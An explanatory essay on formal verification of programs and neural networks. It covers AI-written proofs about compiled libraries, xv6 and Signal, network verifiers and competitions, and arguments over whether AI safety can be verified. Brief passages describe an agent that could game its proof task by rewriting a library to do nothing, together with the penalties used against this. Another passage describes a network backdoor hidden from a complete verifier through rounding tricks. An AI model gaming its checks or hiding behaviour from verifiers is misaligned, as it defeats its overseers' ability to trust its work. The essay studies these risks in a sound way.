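Requiring a proof to refer to the specification helps only if the specification is strong enough. If the specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list requires only that the answer be zero or more, the program could return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass. Emergence AI's *VCG* introduces a system that rejects proofs that don't refer to the specification. When Vempaty and colleagues tested it on two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% of the fully verified programs in one set and 14.82% in the other failed hidden tests. Weak specifications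 are one likely cause, but the study did not rule out errors in translation or in the tests.

### The dispute over "formally verified software"

In the 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people trust mathematical proofs because mathematicians read, discuss and reuse them. They thought nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs. Proof assistants answer part of the objection, since a computer can check the steps, but people still have to read the specification.

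AI has made the problem more urgent. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the current interest in verification mainly to AI coding, which leaves people with programs they don't understand and also makes proofs easier to produce. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* reports that 4% of the specifications on GitHub in TLA+, a language for describing system designs, contain the word "Claude", and that beginners who use AI to write these specifications get poor results.

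In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved. A person can easily check a bug report, but a proof makes a claim about every input and depends on definitions that are hard to check. When experts produced a few verified systems, their reputations and years of peer review gave some protection against trivial theorems, but Keles thinks this protection can't keep up with the number of proofs AI now produces. Anthropic describes work in which Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs remove the compiler from the trusted computing base, but Keles notes that models of the processor and of Linux remain in it.

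Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, call the recent backlash "half right". They accept that a proof means little if nobody has reviewed the model and the specification. But they regard these as engineering problems with known solutions, and cite seL4 and CompCert as evidence that careful teams can solve them. In their view, much of the criticism is really about unreviewed work by AI.

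The two sides agree on most of the facts. For seL4, "formally verified" refers to published theorems, a list of assumptions and more than fifteen years of use. For most of the programs in Vempaty and colleagues' experiment, it would mean little more than that the program finishes. Keles's proposal would make that difference clear with a few extra words, without weakening any claim that Tolmach and Klaus make for seL4.

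### What programs offer a proof

The binary search proof can follow the code line by line because each instruction has a defined meaning. After "low = mid + 1", low is one more than mid. Neural networks have this advantage too, since they consist of arithmetic operations with exact rules, including rules for rounding.

Programs also have modules with contracts between them, whereas the layers of a trained network have no such contracts. These contracts let Beckert and colleagues verify the Java sorter one method at a time. seL4's developers use the same approach on a larger scale. They prove security properties of the specification, and the proof of functional correctness carries those properties over to the C code.

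The idea behind binary search is that the target value can only be in the part of the list not yet discarded. This is the loop's invariant, and the programmer had it in mind before writing the loop. Gradient descent produces networks without providing any such invariant for them.

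## Checking compiled code after it is written

The seL4 and CompCert teams developed their programs and proofs together, but most software has no proof and was written without plans for one. In the 2022 post, rwallace listed checking an inscrutable program after it is built as one of the approaches that fail. Compiled code is a good test of that claim because a compiler turns readable source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions without the programmer's comments and usually without most of the names. Researchers had already proved theorems about some binaries, including seL4's compiled kernel. In the autumn of 2026, several teams used AI agents to write such proofs for existing software.

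### Static analysis and malware analysis

A static analyser examines a program without running it. One common kind works out the range of values that each variable can have at each line:

```
i = 0
while i < 10:
    table[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

Here the analyser finds that i lies between 0 and 9 whenever the program writes to the table. If the table has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, the program never writes outside it. The analysis requires no information about what the table is for.

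Ranges don't record how variables are related, so a sound analyser that relies on them also gives false alarms. If x lies between 0 and 10 and y is a copy of x, then x − y + 1 is always 1. An analyser that uses only the ranges calculates only that the result lies between −9 and 11, so it warns of a possible division by zero if the program divides by that result.

An analyser carefully designed for one family of programs can avoid false alarms on them. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser from the École normale supérieure in Paris, proved that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors such as division by zero. The analysis covered 132,000 lines of C and took about an hour and twenty minutes. Astrée's developers had studied this kind of software and added special rules for it, including some for digital filters. They also had Astrée analyse the source code rather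 than the compiled code.

Malware analysts usually have only the binary. In 2010 they analyzed Stuxnet, a program that had spread through industrial computers, and found that it looked for motor drives running at 807 to 1,210 hertz, then changed their speed while hiding the change from operators. From this and other details, the analysts concluded that its makers wanted to damage uranium centrifuges in Iran. They could recover that purpose because people had written the instructions to carry it out. Showing that a program has no harmful function is harder than finding one, because it requires accounting for all the code.

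### Thompson's compiler and the xz backdoor

Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" why reading source code isn't enough. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler to add a secret master password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the clean source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the compromised compiler produces another compromised compiler, which still adds the password to the login program.

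Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not completely create yourself. The malicious code is still in the binary, so checking the binary could reveal it, though an attacker could also tamper with the tools used to read it. In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure. You compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary came from that source, and compilation always gives the same output, the final binary should match the suspect one bit for bit.

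An attack in 2024 used a simpler method. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz, a compression library, for over two years, became a maintainer and released versions with a backdoor. Some versions of Linux load xz into their server for SSH, the standard tool for remote access, and on those machines the backdoor let anyone with a certain secret key run commands. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine over SSH took about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz.

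The attacker had hidden the harmful machine code in files that looked like test data. A build script, altered only in the release packages, inserted the code into the library. Random testing had essentially no chance of activating the backdoor, which responded only to messages signed with the attacker's key.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

*Formally Verified Big Step Semantics out of x86-64 Binaries* (Roessle, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2019) presented a method for verifying binaries without their source, based on a model of 1,625 processor instructions. Proofs about binaries have often required a lot of human work for little code. The eleven examples in *IsaBIL* (Griffin, Dongol and Raad, 2025) totalled 273 lines of C, or 612 machine instructions, and took 3,266 lines of Isabelle. The largest example was a proof that cURL, a program for transferring data, contained a known bug.

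In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, announced proofs about code in 123 open-source libraries. They started from the fuzz harnesses that these projects already had in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

1. The pipeline compiles the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors. It includes extra checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes, since these errors might otherwise go unnoticed.
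2. It combines the program with a formal model of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem automatically. The theorem states that for every input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, whatever the modelled operating system returns.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The pipeline then generates a theorem about the repaired program for the agent to prove.

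An agent could cheat in the last step by rewriting the library so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. To discourage this, the developers penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and audited the changes.

The project covered 239 entry points, the places where a harness starts running a library, and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). A typical proof had about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That binary has about thirty times as many instructions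 as all of Griffin and colleagues' examples combined.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzers can try only a tiny share of them. The agents found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because they run fastest on small files.

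The guarantee has several limits. The model covers single-threaded programs that contain all their library code, but most people run these libraries on other processors and load shared code at run time. Where the agent repaired a bug, the theorem covers only the repaired library, so users don't get the guarantee until they install the repair. For some targets, Anthropic also published specifications that it could not prove.

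### One harness, many ways to use a library

A fuzz harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to a library. Lim and colleagues argue that a proof about the harness therefore covers only one way of using the library. They illustrate this with a small invented library that reads a stream of data in pieces. The library should limit each request to the number of bytes remaining, but it mistakenly uses the total length as the limit.

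Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice. On the second read only 24 bytes remain, but the library checks the request against the total length of 64, so it copies all 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness in the example reads only once, when the remaining length and the total length are the same. A proof that the harness never crashes is therefore correct, even though the library still has the bug.

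Lim and colleagues found that, in 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public, the harnesses called an average of 22.1% of the available functions. For the widely used library cJSON, the figure was 6.5%. The researchers then had AI agents write broader harnesses that make calls in any order the documentation permits. These reached 89.3% and exposed new bugs when used for testing.

They have not yet proved the broader harnesses free of crashes, which will be harder. A prover can follow a fixed series of calls from start to finish, but if the program can make any number of calls in any order, the proof needs an invariant that holds after every call. In the example, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end of the stream. A real library's invariants may involve complicated data structures, and the agent has to find them.

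### The xv6 kernel

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) did need such invariants to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. It runs on several processor cores at once, and an interrupt or a power failure can occur at almost any moment.

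Their framework, MachCSL, extends a logic for programs that share memory. In this logic, a proof about one function needs to mention only the memory and registers that function may use. If two functions use separate memory, neither can change anything the other's proof relies on. If they share memory, a lock controls access, and the proof attaches an invariant to the lock. A function may assume the invariant when it takes the lock and must restore it before releasing the lock. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore prove each function separately, even though eight cores could be running the kernel at the same time.

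The main theorem describes what a user can see. If someone types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem holds for any interleaving of the cores. It also covers files that must survive a power failure, so it depends on nearly everything the kernel does. Since the proof is about the bytes of the finished binary, it doesn't assume that the compiler is correct. It also covers the boot code and assembly code, which seL4's proofs assume to be correct.

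The proof has about 1.6 million lines and took 102 days, including building the framework. The proof of seL4, a kernel of similar size, took about 20 person-years, though the theorems differ. Claude wrote most of the proofs, but the researchers planned the approach in detail and wrote prompts about three times as long as the paper in total. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and a bug in the official RISC-V model.

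According to the paper, xv6 was not designed with verification in mind. The researchers fixed the bugs and made a few other small changes, such as disabling some debugging code meant for students. But Kaashoek is one of xv6's original authors, so someone who knew why the kernel should work was directing the agents.

### Signal and x86

Avoiding crashes is only a small part of what users need from an encrypted messaging app. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Cryptographers had already studied the protocol's design, but a coding error can undermine a sound design.

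The proofs are in Lean. Kohli and Chaudhuri put their length at over three million lines, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million for the whole study. The verified binary is a harness that uses Signal's library for conversations between two people, so the proofs don't cover the entire library. The proofs establish the security properties that the team specified, as Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) notes. To specify these properties, people had to decide what the encryption should achieve, which wasn't necessary for the no-crash theorems.

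Ordinary PCs and most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete run of a small x86 program under Linux. The proof was difficult partly because glibc, the standard Linux library, chooses code optimised for the particular processor. Its text-comparison routine has 316 instructions on the processor Zellic used, compared with 14 in the simpler library that Anthropic's proofs relied on. This is an early result, because the theorem assumes that exact processor and would still hold if the program crashed during start-up.

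### Crashes, intended behaviour and malice

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, but some fuzzing harnesses also check the output. For example, a harness might compress a file, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that decompression always restores the original file.

In other cases, a description of the intended behaviour already exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the compression format's published standard. Claude proved that a new interpreter for part of the Python language agrees with a formal description of Python. The team then compared it with the usual Python interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. Those tests were still useful because the proof couldn't show that the formal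 description matched the Python people use.

Ruling out malice is harder still. A no-crash proof made from a fuzz test would probably not have exposed the xz backdoor. The attacker's build script inserted the harmful code only into x86 Linux packages, so a RISC-V version would not have contained it. Even on x86, the code did nothing unless the SSH server had loaded it, so it would have stayed inactive in a fuzz harness. Anyone who can change the tests can also alter what a proof made from them establishes. In 2023, the attacker persuaded OSS-Fuzz to switch off a feature when testing xz, and the backdoor later relied on that feature.

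A proof of full behaviour excludes much more. If a compiler like Thompson's had altered xv6 so that "echo hello world" printed something else, the proof would have failed, because it covers the compiled bytes. But the theorem restricts what the system may print without requiring it to print anything, so a backdoor that froze the machine after a secret command could satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. The proof checker, Rocq, depends on a compiler too, so in principle an attacker could use Thompson's trick on it.

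### What the proofs required

These results show that engineers can prove important properties of a program that nobody designed for verification. That contradicts the strongest version of rwallace's claim, that the proof has to develop along with the program. But the libraries, xv6 and Signal all have public source code that people wrote and understood. The agents have not yet done this for a large program that nobody understands, which is the case rwallace had in mind. Three conditions made the proofs possible, and a neural network meets only one of them well.

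Every instruction in compiled code has an exact meaning. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that verifying existing source code requires a precise mathematical account of its language, which older languages such as COBOL may lack. Verifying the binary avoids this problem, because one model of the processor covers programs compiled from any language. Neural networks also have exact meanings if the proof specifies the order of the arithmetic. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. The hardware that runs networks adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary, so a proof must either fix the order or cover every order that could occur.

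The no-crash property also applies to any program. Engineers could prove it for the software that runs a language model, but they would learn almost nothing about the weights from the proof. The software finishes normally whether the model gives a user dangerous instructions or refuses. Researchers can state some useful properties of a network without understanding how it works, such as that a slight change to a photograph doesn't change its label. But nobody has defined "never helps anyone build a weapon" in terms of the numbers a network receives and produces.

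The third condition was structure that the programmers and the compiler had left in the code. A binary still has loops, functions that call one another, and fixed rules for passing values between them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could write a specification for each function because each function had a job, and the invariants attached to xv6's locks were rules its programmers already meant the code to follow. A network's layers provide some structure, but training doesn't assign a job to each part, and a backdoor in the weights need not be a separate piece of code. AI agents will probably get better at finding invariants themselves, but this will help with a network only if a reasonably short invariant exists.

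## Proofs about neural networks

Training produces no invariants to guide a proof, so researchers have built verifiers that work directly from a network's weights. These programs calculate bounds on what each unit can output and, where the bounds are too loose, divide the inputs into cases. They can prove a precisely stated property for infinitely many inputs without anyone knowing how the network works, although the calculation may take too long to finish.

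### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a property P of the outputs. The verifier has to show that

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

or find a counterexample, which is an x in X whose output violates P. Usually X is a box that gives each input number a lowest and a highest value, and P consists of linear inequalities between the outputs.

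The standard case is local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. If c is a photograph and ε is the largest permitted change to any of its pixel values, the network is robust at c when

for every x, if |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then label(f(x)) = label(f(c))

An image classifier gives each possible label a score and chooses the highest. If it labels c "panda", the verifier must show that the panda score is higher than every other score throughout the box. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a box that lets each value change by at most one shade up or down contains up to 3^150,528 images, which is far too many to check one by one.

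Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that research has concentrated on local robustness because it needs only an example and a distance, whereas a full specification for images or text is often impossible to write. VNN-LIB, the field's shared language for such problems, reflects that focus, as its first version could describe only one run of one network. It could not directly express the requirement that changing an applicant's gender must not change a loan decision, because that requirement compares two runs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version that allows several networks and several runs of the same network.

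### Bounds and cases

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that y is at most 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and their sum y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The method doesn't account for the fact that the two units can't both output 1, because one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1.

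Splitting on the sign of x recovers that fact. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so they prove the property with a margin.

Branch and bound automates this reasoning. The verifier calculates bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it picks a unit whose sum could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and repeats the process for each. It also tests particular inputs to look for a counterexample. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a single linear formula, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. The procedure is therefore complete in exact arithmetic.

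With k undecided units there can be up to 2^k cases, which is about a billion for 30 units. The real number is often much smaller, because many units keep the same sign throughout the region and splitting on one unit can settle several others, as it did in the example.

Tighter bounds also reduce the number of cases. Linear bound propagation keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs, so related quantities can cancel. If a unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

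ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, which proves that y is at most 1 without splitting.

The verifier can use any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 as a lower bound. A slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives y ≥ x, which shows only that y is at least −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is the exact minimum. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes with a gradient method, much as training does for weights.

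Straight-line bounds can be too loose. Over the same range, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but the best such bounds prove only that it is at most 0.75. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 and bounding each part separately proves the limit of 0.5. In a deep network, loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next, so the leading tools combine linear bounds with splitting and use graphics processors to work on many cases at once.

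### What the hardness results leave possible

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also give a quick way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has such a method, and whether one can exist is the open question of P versus NP.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The statement "x₁ or x₂" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 0 only if both inputs are 0. The proof also has to rule out inputs such as 0.4. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* does this by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0, which is true only when x is 0 or 1. An earlier published proof used a condition that every x between 0 and 1 satisfied, and this one replaces it. Any input that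 produces the required outputs is then a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every puzzle quickly.

Recurrent networks, which feed some of their results back in as inputs, are harder still. Bollig covers the result that it is undecidable whether such a network accepts any input sequence (the emptiness problem). The result depends on exact numbers and sequences of unlimited length. If the number of steps is fixed, engineers can unroll the network into an ordinary one with a copy of its layers for each step. A network on a real chip also has only finitely many states.

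Both results concern the worst case. NP-completeness means that every known method is too slow on some networks, but a particular network may be easy to verify. Chip designers use SAT solvers every day, even though SAT is also NP-complete. Engineers can train networks so that their bounds stay tight, or use a sound verifier and reject any network on which it returns "don't know".

### Arguments that AI safety can't be verified

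Some writers draw a much stronger conclusion from these theorems. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of a highly capable AI is coNP-complete and therefore intractable. CoNP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems that require showing that no counterexample exists. Yao answers the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice by arguing that a capable AI with bad goals would seek out edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case.

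This answer confuses the worst input with the worst network. An AI may well search for the most harmful input, but a proof already covers every input in its region. The complexity theorem is about the networks that take the verifier longest to check. Such networks exist, and Yao describes one whose dangerous behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key. A developer who required a proof before release would not release that network. The theorem doesn't settle whether the networks people want to use can be verified.

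Yao also says the result still holds if some errors are acceptable. But that theorem requires the tolerated error rate to be smaller than the smallest possible nonzero rate. For a system with a million equally likely inputs, the tolerated rate must be below one in a million, which allows no errors.

Another of Yao's theorems states that robustly safe networks have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training will almost never find one. The small network above is a counterexample for one simple property. Its four weights are 1, −1, 1 and 1. If each changes by up to 0.1, the output still can't exceed 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, below the limit of 1.5. All the networks in that range of weights have the property, and the range has positive volume. Yao's proof sketch is about the boundary between safe and unsafe networks, which can have zero volume even when the set of safe networks does not.

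Gumbau Mezquita relies partly on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite machines at once. Like Rice's theorem, it doesn't rule out checking a particular machine.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a general AI could adequately audit another general AI, so the auditor would need its own auditor, and so on without end. The no-crash proofs of October 2026 suggest that this regress can be avoided for properties that people can state formally. Claude found those proofs, and a small proof checker confirmed them even though it could not have found them itself.

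Yao's best argument extends Bollig's point about recognising dogs. If people can't write down all the rules for a task, they also can't write down everything a safe system must avoid. This rules out proving complete safety for such tasks, but not proving narrower properties that people can state.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, which contain 553 networks and 3,618 separate problems. The previous year's contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The networks vary enormously in size:

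| Benchmark | Task | Parameters (weights and constants) | Effective number of inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generating images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
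| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 |

The tools may not be able to solve every benchmark in the contest. They have about 100 seconds on average for a CIFAR-100 problem and 20 minutes for a VGGNet16 problem, and score nothing if they run out of time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge. The transformers in the ViT benchmark share their basic design with language models but are at least ten thousand times smaller than one with a billion parameters.

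A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, the second must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. This check exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find.

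α,β-CROWN came first. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University created with the AI coding tool Claude Code in two months. With such a heavy penalty for errors, that is good evidence that an AI-written verifier can be accurate on these problems, though nobody has proved the verifier itself correct. SobolBox, in twelfth place, can report that a property holds after sampling the network's outputs and searching for extreme values. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", so they are closer to test results than to proofs.

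Simple methods can do surprisingly well. The tool SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds, but never splits the problem into cases. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools, though all four entered fewer benchmarks.

### Robust and wrong

Local robustness requires the network's answer at x to match its answer at c, whether or not that answer is correct. A network that labels every photograph "cat" is therefore robust at every photograph. If a network mistakes a stop sign in a photograph for a speed limit sign, a robustness proof at that photograph shows that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy the proof covers.

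Researchers can avoid this by choosing photographs that the network already labels correctly. The proof then shows that the network also labels every permitted variation of those photographs correctly, as long as the permitted changes are too small to alter what the picture shows. But it covers only the box around each chosen photograph. Two pictures of the same dog taken a second apart usually differ in many pixels by far more than a few shades, so the second falls outside the box around the first.

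Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain that a specification should ideally cover all the inputs a network will meet in use. Since nobody has a mathematical definition of that set, researchers approximate it with small regions around the training examples. If a verifier proves that a network is robust for 90 of 100 randomly sampled photographs, engineers can estimate how often it would succeed on similar photographs in future, but that statistical estimate doesn't prove the network is robust for new photographs.

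The distance also has to reflect differences that matter to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes the picture but can change many pixel values a great deal, so ordinary robustness proofs don't cover it. The mismatch is worse for text, because a language network receives numbers that stand for words, and a small change to those numbers may not correspond to any sentence. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the general difficulty of connecting a proof about a network's numbers to the problem people care about.

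### Rounding errors

Most network verifiers treat the weights and inputs as real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but a deployed network rounds after nearly every operation. Over the real numbers, the function SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A proof that SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers therefore doesn't hold for the program that computes it.

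Such a difference matters only when an output is very close to the limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a rough idea of how often that happens by accident. The researchers translated networks from VNN-COMP into C and reran the known counterexamples for 208 violated properties. At least one counterexample still worked for all but two of the properties.

But attackers can look for the exceptions. In another 2021 paper, Jia and Rinard found altered images that changed a network's answer even though a complete verifier had declared the network robust to such changes. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor from a complete verifier. Their network added and cancelled very large numbers, so the verifier's arithmetic lost the small number that controlled the hidden behaviour. A real-number proof is therefore weaker evidence about a network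 from an untrusted supplier than about one that engineers trained themselves.

Some tools reduce the gap. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A proof also holds for the deployed network if it leaves a margin larger than any possible rounding error. VNN-LIB 2.0 requires users to declare which kind of number each network uses, which they couldn't do in the first version. But ONNX, the standard file format for networks, still doesn't specify the order of additions, which affects rounding.

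Rounding also affects how VNN-COMP judges counterexamples. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample must meet the specification exactly before it can override another tool's proof.

Another option is to verify the code that runs the network, using tools that model rounding exactly. NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark released in October 2025, tests how well this works. It has 912 small C programs, from single functions to whole networks. The researchers established most of the right answers by construction, by trying every input, or by running a known counterexample. They gave each of eight established software verifiers fifteen minutes of processor time per program.

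On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, wrong verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also reported 121 violations that didn't exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. The VNN-COMP networks, with 64 to 512 neurons, were at the limit of what these tools could handle. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 problems about controllers trained by trial and error, and the other seven tools solved none. No tool solved any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probabilities.

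Progress since then has been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version raised the number of correct verdicts to 231 but gave ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong. An earlier release of the benchmark had also exposed a faulty induction method in ESBMC that produced hundreds of wrong verdicts. For now, engineers can usually get a proof about an idealised version of a fairly large network or an exact proof about a tiny one.

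### The ACAS Xu safety properties

Proofs are most useful when people can say what a network must do in terms of its inputs. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system wrote nine such properties. The third is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone.

The formal version replaces each phrase with a range. The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead. Its heading is almost exactly opposite to the drone's, and both are flying at more than 950 feet per second. The network selects the instruction with the lowest score, so the property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score in this region.

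This property rules out a clearly wrong answer across a whole class of dangerous encounters, whereas local robustness depends on the network's answer at a particular example. A proof also covers the values that Jia and Rinard's enumeration rounded away. Because the network has only five inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the states of the units, which keeps the number of cases manageable.

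The engineers could write the property because each input is a physical quantity and they knew which combinations were dangerous. But a network that advised turning into the other aircraft's path would still satisfy the property, so the other properties matter too, as does checking the whole sequence of manoeuvres.

### A drug-dosing controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves a property of a whole sequence of decisions. Its neural network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every twelve hours, the network receives the patient's current concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. The goal was to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

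A network verifier can't prove this by itself, because the concentration follows exponential curves and the treatment has no fixed end. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a simpler property of the network that would be enough. In their model, each dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which it declines. The height of the peak is the dose multiplied by a number K, which depends on the patient's blood volume and on how fast the body absorbs and removes the drug. If c is the current concentration, the network must always choose a dose for which

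c + K × dose ≤ limit

If the limit is 20, K is 0.005 and the current concentration is 14, the dose can be at most 1,200. Because the inequality is linear, the network verifier Marabou can check it for every concentration up to the limit and every temperature, blood count, age and weight in the permitted ranges.

The researchers then used the proof assistant Rocq to show that this is enough. Suppose the concentration is within the limit when a dose is due. If the doses are far enough apart, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most K × dose, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose is due, when the same argument applies. This is an invariant like the one for insertion sort. The researchers derived it from the drug's behaviour, without needing to know how the network chooses a dose.

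Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. K differs between patients, and engineers have to rerun the check whenever it changes. The published theorem also totals only the doses that the controller gives, leaving out any drug already in the blood, even though that drug influences the first dose. The same argument should extend to this drug if its amount is already declining.

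The medical model is also simplified. It treats the body as a single compartment and assumes that patients swallow the drug, but doctors give vancomycin through a drip for most severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them. The property they proved rules out overdoses in the model, but a controller that always gave almost no vancomycin would also satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

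## Inspecting a trained network's weights

A verifier can check a property only after somebody has stated it. The malware analysts who studied Stuxnet had no such statement and learned the program's purpose by reading its code. Interpretability researchers try to do the same with trained networks. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about this research, compares a network's weights to a compiled binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the contents of memory, and its neurons, or combinations of them, to variables.

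### What interpretability methods return

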